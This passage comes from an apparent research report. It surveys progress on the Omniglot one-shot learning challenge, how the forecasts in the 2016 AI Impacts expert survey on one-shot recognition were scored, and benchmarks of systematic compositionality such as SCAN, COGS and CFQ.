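- **Learning to learn:** using experience with related concepts to make a new one easier.

Their experiments support compositionality, learning to learn and causality unequally. Disabling either of the first two made BPL worse at several tasks. Scrambling the order and direction of strokes made its drawing films easier to tell from people's, which is some evidence for causality. For classification, however, they inferred the value of causality from BPL's lead over networks that differed from it in many other ways. For example, BPL had learned from recordings of pen movements and the networks only from images.

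The statement that networks of the time did worse than people was a true present-failure claim. The prediction about the three principles is closer to a method claim, since it implies that networks without them would keep falling short. It is not an in-principle claim, because Lake and colleagues thought that neural networks "might rise to" the challenge by adopting the principles, and that a system could conceivably learn causal structure for itself.

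In 2019 they wrote that causal and compositional components, "whether learned or built in", were the key to all five tasks. That wording makes the prediction hard to refute. If an ordinary network passed every task, someone could always reply that it must have learned the right structure during training. (Lake went on to study compositionality in language-like tasks.)

### How networks reduced the classification error

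Machine-learning researchers took up classification more eagerly than the other four tasks. The 2016 survey of AI researchers also included one-shot recognition among its milestones.

A siamese network consists of two copies of a network that share the same weights. Each copy turns one image into a list of numbers, and training moves the lists closer when the images show the same character and further apart when they don't. To classify a new drawing, the system picks the candidate whose list is most similar to the drawing's.

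Matching networks, from 2016, use a similar comparison but train on problems in the same format as the test. Each training step sets up a small one-shot problem with randomly chosen characters and adjusts the weights so that the network does better on such problems. This is meta-learning, or training on many small learning tasks to get better at learning new ones. Prototypical networks, from 2017, average the lists of numbers for all the examples of a character and compare a new drawing with that average. With only one example, the average is the example itself, so on Omniglot the two designs differ only in how they measure distance.

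Matching networks had an error rate of 6.2% and prototypical networks 4.0%, but these figures aren't directly comparable with the human 4.5% because researchers had changed the task, as Lake and colleagues pointed out in 2019. The wrong answers now came from many alphabets, whereas before they had shared one alphabet and often looked alike. Systems could also train on more alphabets in advance, and researchers counted rotations of each background character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as new characters. Together, these two changes raised the number of background characters from 964 to 4,800.

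To measure the effect, Lake and colleagues retrained a prototypical network under the original rules. The table compares error rates from their report:

| System | Original task | Original task, five background alphabets | Original task plus rotated characters | Mixed alphabets plus rotated characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – | – |
| Convolutional network (2015) | 13.5% | 23.2% | – | – |
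| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | – | – | – |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% | 2.5% |

(The report's discussion gives BPL's error on the original task as 4.5%, but its table and the 2015 paper both have 3.3%.)

Under the original rules, the prototypical network did no better than the plain convolutional network of 2015. Most of its apparent improvement came from adding rotated characters, which cut its error from 13.7% to 6.0%. Mixing the alphabets and adding more of them account for roughly the last two points. The best neural result on the original task was an error of 7.3%, from a recursive cortical network, which has more compositional structure than most networks.

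The progress may still have been real. The attentive recurrent comparator, a network that compares two images by alternating between them, had an error rate of 1.5% on characters from a single alphabet, well below the human rate, with no built-in knowledge of strokes. Its advantage was extra training on rotated and distorted copies of the background characters.

Whether that advantage is fair depends on what the test is for. Lake and colleagues objected to the rotated characters because most people know only one or a few alphabets, and they wanted machines to learn from equally little. But adults have also spent decades looking at objects and handling pens, experience that a network starting from random weights lacks. Lake and colleagues partly accept this, allowing that random distortions might stand in for prior knowledge in the human visual system. The 1.5% result is good evidence that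 a network without built-in strokes can recognise new characters as well as people do, but not that it can do so from as little background as BPL had.

Researchers kept using the easier version. *Learning to Learn with Indispensable Connections* (2023) still trains on 1,200 characters and rotated copies of them, tests on the other 423, and ignores which alphabet a character belongs to.

### One-shot drawing since 2019

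Lake and colleagues saw much less progress on the other tasks. Neural networks could draw new examples of a character, but the results often varied too much or too little, and nobody had tested them with human judges. The researchers doubted that the drawings would fool anyone. They called inventing characters to fit an alphabet a "wide open challenge" for neural networks, but thought that inventing characters without that constraint was within reach.

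Two of the next attempts involved Lake or Tenenbaum, who had both helped set the original challenge. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (Feinman and Lake, 2020) kept BPL's stroke-by-stroke program but used neural networks to generate each stroke's starting point and shape. Each stroke in this model depends on the drawing so far, whereas BPL's strokes are largely independent. Feinman and Lake reported results on four tasks and left generating new characters for an alphabet to future work. Liang, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2022) also built a model that draws in strokes, described in *Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models*, but theirs learns the strokes from images alone, without pen recordings. They tested it on three of the five tasks.

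Other researchers used diffusion models, which underlie many image generators. These models are trained to remove noise from images, and they make a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In *Diffusion Models as Artists*, Boutin, Fel and colleagues (2023) gave such models a single drawing and had them produce variations. They scored each variation on originality (how far it departs from the original drawing) and recognisability (whether a classifier still assigns it to the right category).

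On Omniglot, the diffusion models came closer to people than older kinds of image generator did. But Boutin and colleagues used an easier split of the data, in which every alphabet appears in training and only three characters from each are new. They also criticised Omniglot because the original workers were told to copy each character accurately, which left little room for originality, and because 20 drawings per character are too few for a detailed analysis. For their main comparison they used doodles from the online game Quick, Draw!, with 500 drawings in each of 665 categories.

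People were still ahead on the doodles. At a fairly high level of originality, the classifier recognised 96% of human drawings and about 92% of those from the best diffusion model. A year later, *Latent Representation Matters* (Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues, 2024) described the gap as "almost closed". Its best models were trained to represent drawings of the same thing in similar ways, an idea borrowed from prototypical networks.

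Both studies used neural networks to assess the drawings, and Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that these may not match human perception. The network that scored recognisability in the 2024 study was a prototypical network, so it may also have favoured models trained in a similar way. The results show that machine drawings now resemble human ones on two sensible measures, but not whether the drawings would pass a visual Turing test.

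Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, did use human judges, and their method is the most direct challenge to BPL. It uses no pen recordings, background alphabets or model of how people write. Given one image, it covers the ink with ten overlapping blobs and scatters new points within each blob to make a thicker, fuzzier version of the character. To classify a drawing, it measures how well two fuzzy versions overlap. To draw, it makes hundreds of fuzzy versions, trains a small neural network to produce blends of them and thins the results back into lines.

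Twenty judges identified the machine's drawings 52% of the time across the three drawing tasks, which is close to BPL's results and not reliably different from chance. With so few judges, the true rate could be as high as about 56%. On new examples of a given character, the judges were right 57.5% of the time, which is reliably above chance. In the classification task, the method was wrong 29% of the time, about nine times as often as BPL. Zou and Kurtz left out parsing, which they considered less central.

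These results weaken the argument that a program must represent pen strokes to draw convincing characters. They also support the 2019 forecast about inventing characters from nothing, since judges identified the machine's inventions only 47.5% of the time. But the method misidentifies more than a quarter of characters, so it has not matched people and doesn't refute the broader claim that human-level performance on all five tasks needs more structure.

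*Learning to Infer Generative Template Programs for Visual Concepts* (Jones, Chaudhuri and Ritchie, 2024) went in the opposite direction, towards more symbolic structure. Its system writes a drawing program with gaps in it from a small group of examples. The fixed part captures what the examples have in common, and filling the gaps in different ways produces new drawings. The same program also divides each example into matching parts. Jones and colleagues report that the system largely matches BPL and Feinman and Lake's model on these two Omniglot tasks, and it also works on coloured layouts and 3D shapes. A person still has to write the drawing language for each kind of image.

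### A challenge that researchers left unfinished

Each of these later models met only part of the original demand, since none took on all five tasks. BPL did, with an extension for inventing characters, but judges could tell its pen movements from a person's slightly more often than chance. By the BPL paper's own standard, then, the demand was nearly met on the day it was published. A 2026 survey of the field, *Towards a universal language of concepts*, still uses BPL's 2015 results to describe Omniglot.

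One reason is that classification is faster and cheaper to test. A computer can mark thousands of classification answers in seconds, whereas each drawing task needs a new experiment with dozens of paid human judges for every model. Researchers who want to compare many designs quickly will choose classification. In their 2020 paper, Feinman and Lake listed nine other models that researchers had tried on Omniglot, five of them only on classification.

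The easier version of classification also approached saturation, the point where the best systems score too close to the top for a test to distinguish them. Once several methods had error rates between 2% and 5%, publishing another offered little gain. A newcomer could easily have concluded that Omniglot was solved, even though the networks had not reached human level under the original rules.

Some researchers had good reasons to move on from the challenge. Boutin and colleagues needed more drawings per category, and Jones and colleagues wanted a method that worked on more than handwriting. A model that can do all five tasks, but only with pen-drawn characters, is of limited use to either group.

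A lack of success can mean a lack of attempts, which makes forecasts hard to judge. Suppose someone had predicted in 2015 that no neural network would perform all five tasks at a human level by 2025. None of the later models above disproves this, but most of their designers weren't trying to. The results for those models also don't show the limits of general-purpose models in 2026, which can examine an image and write a program to draw it. To test the prediction fairly, someone would need to run the five tasks on such a model under the original rules, with human judges.

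## What researchers surveyed in 2016 expected of one-shot recognition

The researchers who created the Omniglot challenge predicted which ingredients a successful machine would need, but not when one would succeed. In May and June 2016, a survey asked machine-learning researchers for dates and probabilities. Two of its questions were about recognising kinds of object that were absent from a system's training data.

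### The survey and its two milestones

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey with three colleagues and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS or ICML conferences, two of the field's main venues, and 352 (21%) responded. The survey had 32 milestones, but each person saw four, chosen at random, so only 32 people got the one-shot question.

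AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) sets out the two milestones:

- **Grouping:** "correctly group" pictures of kinds of object that the system has never met, after training on a comparable labelled collection that has none of the same classes. The classes should resemble those in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
- **One-shot recognition:** "see only one labeled image of a new object", then "recognize the object in real world scenes", and do this "to the extent that a typical human can", including "in a wide variety of settings". The system "may train on labeled images of other objects".

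In the one-shot question's example, the system should be able to recognise platypuses in nature photographs after seeing one picture of a platypus. The question also mentioned early work on one-shot learning, including the siamese network tested on Omniglot.

Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The one-shot milestone has a loose human standard, but the grouping milestone has no required accuracy, so "correctly" could mean 70% of the time or 99%.

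### Two ways of asking for the same forecast

The survey asked half the respondents how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half for the chance that the milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were:

| Milestone | Years until a 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years |
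|---|---|---|
| Grouping | 2 / 4.5 / 6.5 | 50% / 75% / 99% |
| One-shot recognition | 4.5 / 8 / 20 | 25% / 60% / 90% |

The half of respondents who gave years thought one-shot recognition had a 50% chance of arriving by 2024, while the half who gave probabilities thought it had only a 25% chance by 2026. They disagreed more about grouping, which the first half considered 90% likely within six and a half years and the second half considered 50% likely within ten.

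About 16 people answered each version of the one-shot question, so chance could explain some of the difference. But AI Impacts found that on most of the survey's questions, respondents gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), suggests that many respondents had no settled view and came up with an answer on the spot, which would make them sensitive to small changes in wording.

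Grace and colleagues combined the two sets of answers, which gave a 50% chance of one-shot recognition within 9.4 years of the survey, by late 2025. The more commonly quoted date of 2024 comes only from the respondents who gave years.

### How the 2023 scoring treated the two milestones

Patrick Levermore gave these forecasts a Brier score of 0.21 in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, written for Rethink Priorities in early 2023. He used only the answers given in years and judged that grouping had been achieved and one-shot recognition had not. The score would have been worse if the researchers had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to arrive 1.5 times as fast (0.29). For one-shot recognition, those changes would have moved the 50% point from eight years to twelve, or to a little over five.

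Levermore warned that the rounding method made the score less reliable. The survey was six and a half years old, and Levermore subtracted one year because "feasible" allows a laboratory a year to do the work. Scoring therefore required each milestone's probability at 5.5 years, but the survey had only three points per milestone. Levermore rounded down to the nearest of these, or up to 10% if the forecast was lower than that.

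For one-shot recognition, this gives 10% and a score of 0.01. A straight line between the survey's points would give 21% and a score of 0.05. The grouping forecast becomes 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone was achieved, so Levermore's verdict on grouping had no effect on the overall score. A straight line would give 70%, which scores 0.09 if the milestone was achieved and 0.49 if it wasn't.

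Other verdicts, which Levermore called "a little subjective", had a large effect on the overall score. Changing the verdict on one-shot recognition alone would raise it from 0.21 to 0.24. Levermore first published a score of 0.19, then changed the verdicts on two milestones: beating the best players at the video game *StarCraft 2*, and explaining a program's moves in a game. The *StarCraft* forecast counted as 50%, so changing its verdict made no difference, and the whole increase to 0.21 came from the other milestone.

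Levermore also tested whether the researchers knew which milestones would come first, by randomly reassigning their forecasts among the milestones. The reassigned forecasts scored 0.31, much worse than the real forecasts' 0.21, and Levermore took this as slight evidence that the researchers did know. But the 0.31 came from a single random reassignment. Under Levermore's method, the average over all possible reassignments is about 0.27, and roughly one in nine would score at least as well as the real forecasts, so the evidence that the researchers could put the milestones in order is weak.

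### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with authors from the 2021 conferences. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 people responded, or 17%. (Another team had run a similar survey in 2019, which Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) describe in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public", which is a stricter condition than "feasible", so their dates are not directly comparable.)

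Alexander compares the 2016 and 2022 answers and grades the milestones again, as of mid-2023:

| Milestone | 50% date in the 2016 survey | 50% date in the 2022 survey | Alexander's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping | 2020.5 | 2025 | Achieved in 2021 |
| One-shot recognition | 2024 | 2027 | Not achieved by June 2023 |

The 2016 forecast for grouping looks very accurate. But if Alexander's verdict is right, the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to reach the same milestone in three years, when it already had. The organisers had kept such milestones so that the survey would match the first one.

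One possible explanation is that respondents had a stricter standard than Alexander for grouping images "correctly". Alexander suggests instead that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but not impossible problem, and keep choosing it as time passes. If they had done this consistently, the one-shot forecast would have stayed eight years away, moving from 2024 to 2030. It moved to 2027, halfway between those dates, and the median milestone also slipped by three years over the six years between the surveys.

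A stricter reading of "correctly" can't explain the errors on other milestones. ChatGPT came out about three months after the 2022 survey closed and, by Alexander's count, achieved five milestones that respondents had placed between four and ten years away. Most of the people surveyed in 2022 had not been surveyed in 2016, but AI Impacts recruited them in much the same way. The 2022 group's poor results make it more likely that the 2016 group's accuracy was partly luck.

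AI Impacts ran the survey again in October 2023, after the release of GPT-4. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers responded, with about 250 estimates for each milestone. The combined forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the forecasts for the two image milestones hardly changed. Among respondents who gave years, the typical 50% answer differed from the 2022 one by about 0.2 years for grouping and 1.2 years for one-shot recognition, too little to distinguish from chance. Respondents as a group still gave both milestones at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

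### Whether machines have achieved one-shot recognition

A direct test would show a system and human participants one labelled picture of something they had never encountered, then ask them to find it in ordinary photographs taken in many settings. Existing research covers parts of this test.

Lee and DiCarlo (2022) measured how people learn to tell unfamiliar 3D objects apart when the objects appear from widely varying angles. They also tested people who had seen only one image of each object, and turned the results into a benchmark for models. The benchmark provides new objects and a human standard, but the objects are computer-generated and not part of real scenes.

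ObjectNet is a collection of photographs from real-life settings that removes misleading clues such as an object's usual background. According to AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024), it exposed a gap between models and people that standard tests had hidden. But because it only tests recognition of familiar kinds of object, it doesn't measure whether models can learn a new kind from a single picture.

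The phrase "to the extent that a typical human can" means that a system doesn't have to be perfect. Someone who has seen one photograph of a platypus may well fail to recognise one that is half underwater. The system should be compared with people who are also seeing the object for the first time, since someone who has known platypuses since childhood isn't learning from one image. Without results from such people on the same photographs, nobody can say whether a system with 90% accuracy has passed.

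Whether the system has already seen the object matters even more. The question allows training on "other objects", which implies that the new object must be absent from the labelled training images. Researchers could easily arrange this in 2016, when they usually trained a network on a collection they had chosen themselves. A vision-language model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen many platypuses with captions that name them, and those captions serve as labels. The platypus is also one of the 1,000 categories in the most widely used version of ImageNet. A model can therefore pass the survey's example without learning anything from the one picture it is given.

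If familiar objects count, machines had probably achieved the milestone by 2024, about when the respondents who named a year expected it. The best models of 2024 sorted Bongard-OpenWorld's web photographs almost without error. This is only indirect evidence, because the models saw several labelled photographs from each side of a problem and the concepts were not always single objects. But the survey asked only whether a leading laboratory could build such a system within a year, which makes the milestone easier to meet.

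If the object has to be new to the system, the Bongard-OpenWorld result is weak evidence, because those concepts may have appeared many times in the model's training data. The 2026 experiment by Ogata and colleagues is a closer test. Gemini 4 Argon usually learned a new concept from a single positive example, but it had a hint about what to look for, and the concepts were shapes, textures and patterns, not objects in real scenes. A leading laboratory could probably meet this stricter version of the milestone by late 2026, but the evidence doesn't establish this or show when it first became possible.

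Whether the milestone was achieved by mid-2026, ten years after the survey, also determines which half of the 2016 respondents forecast better. The half who gave probabilities put the chance of one-shot recognition by then at 25%. The other half gave years, and a straight line between their answers puts the chance at about 57%. If the milestone was achieved, the people who gave years would have the better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.56. If it was not, the people who gave probabilities would have the better score, 0.06 against 0.32.

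## Tests of systematic compositionality, 1988 to 2026

Systematic compositionality is the ability to understand new combinations of known parts by understanding the parts and the rules for combining them. Someone who learns what the verb "to dax" means can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice". Omniglot mostly tests whether a learner can pick up a new concept from one example, whereas compositionality tests measure whether the learner can then use that concept together with everything else it knows.

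### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The tests grew out of a philosophical dispute. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that neural networks, which psychologists then called connectionist models, could not explain how people think. The argument runs:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
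2. The best explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that each part means much the same in both.
3. Connectionist networks have no representations with parts. Each representation is a separate item in a list, so a network can have one of these thoughts without the other.
4. Therefore the mind is not a connectionist network, at least at the level where its states represent things.

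To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn compared knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist can memorise the foreign words for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas a native speaker who can say one can also say the other.

The third premise allows for networks without gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could wire a network to infer P from both "P and Q" and "P and Q and R". They objected that someone could just as easily wire a network to make only one of these inferences. If minds were such networks, they wrote, gaps should be the norm.

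Critics attacked all three premises. Against the first, Elman (1998), in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, pointed out that language is only partly regular. English speakers say "the ice melted" and "she melted the ice", but they say "the ice disappeared" and never "she disappeared the ice". Against the second, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that the representation of "coffee" changes with its context, so it differs between a can with coffee and a tree with coffee. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people infer from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" that turtles are slower than Ferraris, which is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected the third premise because researchers had already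 made many attempts to represent structure in neural networks.

Several researchers offered networks as counterexamples, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether these met the challenge. Part of the difficulty is that Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed that a network could implement a symbol system, much as a computer's transistors run a program. McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. Their theory fails if their networks can't explain systematicity, but if the networks explain it by implementing a symbolic "language of thought", the theory isn't an alternative to the language-of-thought account.

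The argument is therefore hard to score as a forecast. It resembles an in-principle claim, but a network that passed a test would refute it only if someone could also show that the network had no symbol-like parts.

### Marcus's binary numbers

*Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) turned the dispute into a test that a network could clearly fail. The training examples are 15 five-digit binary numbers ending in 0, each paired with itself, so 01010 goes with 01010. The network is then given 11111 and has to produce the number that goes with it.

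When Marcus informally asked people, they answered 11111. The two kinds of network most popular with connectionists at the time cannot learn to give this answer. They have separate weights for each output digit, and training adjusts these weights one connection at a time. The last output digit was always 0 in training, so nothing taught the networks to copy it from the input.

Weights that copy all five digits exist, and Marcus stressed that his argument was about what networks learn, not what they can represent. It covers only a defined class of networks trained in a particular way, and Marcus suggested that an architecture that implements operations on variables might avoid the problem. In forecasting terms, his argument is a well-supported method claim about the networks of 1998.

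Elman accepted the result but thought it unimportant. He compared a network trained without any 1s in the last position to a cat reared without seeing horizontal stripes, whose brain fails to develop cells that respond to them. He thought it more interesting to ask whether a network can use a familiar word in a new role.

Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from a toy language. In one set of 1,000 training sentences, "boy" never appeared as the object of a verb. After 5,000 training steps the network still didn't predict "boy" after "the girl talks to", but after 10,000 it did. "Boy" had appeared as the subject of the same verbs as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", so the network had come to represent all four words in similar ways and could predict "boy" as an object, as it did the other three.

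### SCAN

Elman's network could generalise because "boy" shared some contexts with similar words. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, created a test that can remove this help. They called it SCAN, and it is the set of toy commands that Vegner and colleagues discuss. For example, a system has to turn this command into these actions:

- **Command:** jump opposite left and walk thrice
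- **Actions:** LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" applies only to "walk". The whole language has 13 words and six actions.

Lake and Baroni tested 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and then write the actions one at a time. They divided the commands between training and test in several ways:

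| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80%, chosen at random | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Those that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

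The last two splits look alike but gave opposite results. Even when the words "turn left" appear only on their own, the action LTURN appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", and the networks could learn from those how to use it. The action JUMP appears only in the answer to "jump". Inside the network, the vector for "run" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 to "look" and 0.65 to "walk", where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Because "jump" shared no contexts with the other verbs, the network did not learn to represent it like them, and its nearest neighbour had a similarity of only 0.15.

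When training included eight examples of "jump" in longer commands, accuracy on the remaining commands rose to 38%. With 32 examples, it reached 88%. Someone who understood the rule for "twice" would presumably need far fewer.

In a typical run on the "turn left" split, the network made only 45 errors, but they looked odd. All were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else, so the network could handle "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". On the length split, some of the errors came from ending the answer at the wrong point, since the best network's accuracy rose from 21% to 60% when the researchers gave it the correct length.

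Lake and Baroni concluded, correctly, that the models of the time were missing "the ability to extract systematic rules from the training data". They did not forecast that neural networks would go on failing. They suggested several remedies, the first of which was to train a network on many small environments with similar rules so that it learns to find such rules.

Criticism of the test came quickly, some of it from the same researchers. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) switched to commands made of words the network already knew well from other combinations. In one version, the network has to carry out "jump around right" after training on commands such as "jump around left" and "walk right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the 2018 paper found much more generalisation this way but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. *Jump to better conclusions*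 (2018), which Baroni also co-wrote, reversed the task so that the model had to recover the command from the actions. Models that did well on SCAN did not always do well on the reversed version. Researchers therefore knew that a high score on SCAN was weak evidence of rule learning before most of the high scores were reported.

### COGS and CFQ

SCAN's language is tiny and has no nested clauses. Two larger tests followed. (The same idea, applied to pictures, later gave rise to bets on whether image generators could combine objects correctly.)

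COGS, from 2020, tests whether a system can translate English sentences into logical formulas. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula has to represent an act of eating, with a hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. Some test sentences put a noun in a role it never had in training, for example as an object when it had only been a subject. Others use a verb in the passive when it had appeared only in the active, or nest phrases more deeply than any training sentence did.

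*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) restates the original result, in which transformers got 96% to 99% right on test sentences that resembled the training sentences, but only 16% to 35% on out-of-distribution ones.

CFQ, published the same year, tests whether a model can translate a question such as "Who directed Elysium?" into a database query. It introduced a way to measure how hard a split is. Its splits keep individual words and relations about equally common in training and test, while making their combinations as different as possible. Accuracy fell steeply as the combinations diverged. SCAN's "jump" split lacks this control, because the word "jump" is itself distributed very differently between training and test.

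Some of the COGS gap came from notation. Vegner and colleagues describe ReCOGS, a revised version that removes irrelevant symbols from the formulas and separates the effect of long sentences from that of deep nesting. The formulas mean the same as before, but the same models did much better on the sentences with new structures. Some of the models' original errors were therefore poor evidence that they couldn't combine meanings.

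### New designs, extra data and better training

By 2019, the best ordinary recurrent network had raised the score on SCAN's "jump" split from 1.2% to 12.5%. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported a substantially higher score with a network that handles word order and word meaning separately, so "jump" can behave like "walk" in a sentence even though it stands for a different action. Later designs with similar separations, and hybrids of networks and symbolic programs, reached nearly perfect scores on SCAN.

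These results show that a neural network can pass the test, but they don't refute the in-principle claim, because the designers built in some structure. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, object that nobody has shown that such drastic changes work beyond these benchmarks. Their alternative replaces words with numbered slots before training, so a command might become "slot 1 opposite slot 2 twice". With this method, a small Transformer reached 48% on "jump" but only about 20% on "around right". Slots are nearly variables, so even a fair amount of symbolic structure did not guarantee success.

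Data augmentation changes the training data but not the network. A program finds words that occur in similar surroundings and swaps them to make new examples, which could turn "walk twice" into "jump twice". This can greatly reduce errors, as Lake and Baroni's experiment with 32 extra examples suggests. But if the new examples contain the combinations held out for the test, the test is no longer out-of-distribution, because the program has done the recombining and the network has trained on the result. Augmentation therefore refutes neither of the stronger claims, though it is a good way to build a useful system.

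Gains from changing ordinary training settings are harder for a sceptic to explain away. In 2021 Róbert Csordás and colleagues raised a Transformer's out-of-distribution accuracy on COGS from 35% to 81% by adjusting such things as the scaling of the numbers that represent words, how the network represents word positions and when training stops. Earlier researchers had often stopped training once accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off, which can be long before accuracy on unfamiliar ones does.

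Csordás and colleagues improved on the original COGS scores without adding symbolic rules or new data. Their result showed, within about a year, that those scores were not a limit on Transformers of that size. The remaining 19% of errors leave room for a narrower claim about how the method handles sentences with new structures.

### Least-to-most prompting

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a way to pass SCAN without training a network on it. A language model breaks a problem into easier ones, then solves them in order. For SCAN, one prompt contains eight examples of breaking up a command, and another contains 14 examples of translating commands into actions.

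*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the method with the command "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model splits it into four parts and translates them one by one, with each answer added to the prompt before the next step:

1. "Look right" becomes RTURN LOOK.
2. "Look around right" becomes RTURN LOOK four times over, since "around" means acting at each of four turns.
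3. "Look around right thrice" repeats those eight actions three times, which makes 24.
4. "Walk twice" becomes WALK WALK.
5. The full command is the result of step 3 followed by the result of step 4, or 26 actions.

An answer of 26 actions is longer than any in the training set for the length split, a test that Lake and Baroni's networks had failed. None of the steps is hard once the model has the previous answers in its input.

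The model was code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on program code. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that it got 16.7% right with an ordinary prompt and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that it reached only 16% with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples include some reasoning but no separate list of subproblems. Two other versions of GPT-3 scored 76% and 61% with least-to-most prompting, so the method also needed a capable model.

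Writing its answers in Python notation made the task easier for the model, because Python can express "these two actions, four times" in a few symbols and the model didn't have to produce long sequences action by action. In a separate test, language models expanded such expressions into full sequences with an accuracy that was, coincidentally, also 99.7%.

*From Frege to chatGPT* takes the result as evidence that compositional behaviour can emerge in a large network trained mainly to predict the next word. If that is right, the result refutes the in-principle claim. It also counts strongly against a method claim, if "the same kind of model" includes a much larger network trained on much more text.

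The first of two objections is that people supplied the decomposition. SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules, and eight well-chosen examples can show how to break down nearly any command. The model still had to apply the pattern to thousands of new commands, but it didn't learn from raw examples that commands have parts, which Lake and Baroni had required their networks to do.

The second objection is that pretraining had already supplied the combinations. "Jump" is an ordinary English word, and a model's web training data includes phrases such as "jump twice", "jump left" and "jump after running". The "jump" split tests compositionality only if "jump" never appears in a phrase during training. SCAN has also been online since 2017, so the model may have been trained on the commands and their answers. Because outsiders can't check this, Vegner and colleagues suggest limiting claims of strong systematicity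 to models that researchers have trained themselves.

This objection is strong for the "jump" split and weaker for the length split, because knowing English doesn't by itself make anyone good at writing out 26 actions in the right order. If the model had memorised SCAN's answers, it should also have done much better than 16.7% with an ordinary prompt.

### Practice in learning new languages

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023 with the first remedy on their list. Their paper *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* describes meta-learning for compositionality, which trains a standard Transformer on a long series of small tasks, each with its own invented language. In every task the network is given some phrases with their meanings and has to interpret new ones. A word that means "red" in one task means something else in another, so the network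 has to work out meanings from the examples instead of memorising them.

Lake and Baroni gave people a language of the same kind, in which each phrase stood for a row of coloured circles. People and the network each gave the answer that follows from the rules about 80% of the time. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating word for word when a phrase required a different order. The resemblance was partly deliberate, because the researchers had included human-like errors in the training. But the network's correct answers required it to combine words it had only just learned.

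On SCAN and COGS, networks trained this way had error rates below 1% when they had to handle a known word in a new place, as with "jump". They failed SCAN's length split and the COGS sentences with new structures.

This result is the clearest evidence against the in-principle claim, at least for the kind of recombination that Lake and Baroni originally highlighted with "dax" and "jump". The network had no built-in symbols, and because the experimenters controlled its training, it could not have read the answers on the web. The result is weaker evidence against the claim that ordinary training won't produce this ability, because the network's training was far from ordinary. An and Du describe the success as one for networks "optimized specifically for compositional skills". A sceptic can add that people don't seem to need thousands of practice languages, although a child's years of hearing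 one real language may provide similar practice. The network's failures on longer and more deeply nested cases also show that it had not learned rules as general as those Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

### Fine-tuned language models in 2026

In May 2026, SCAN's length split was still defeating some language models with billions of weights. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two openly available models on SCAN, COGS and CFQ. They first had each model imitate correct answers, one piece of text at a time. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced eight complete answers to each problem and training made the better ones more likely. The table gives accuracy after imitation alone, followed by the best result with reinforcement learning:

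| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% → 23.4% | 18.4% → 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% → 71.5% | 78.1% → 79.1% |
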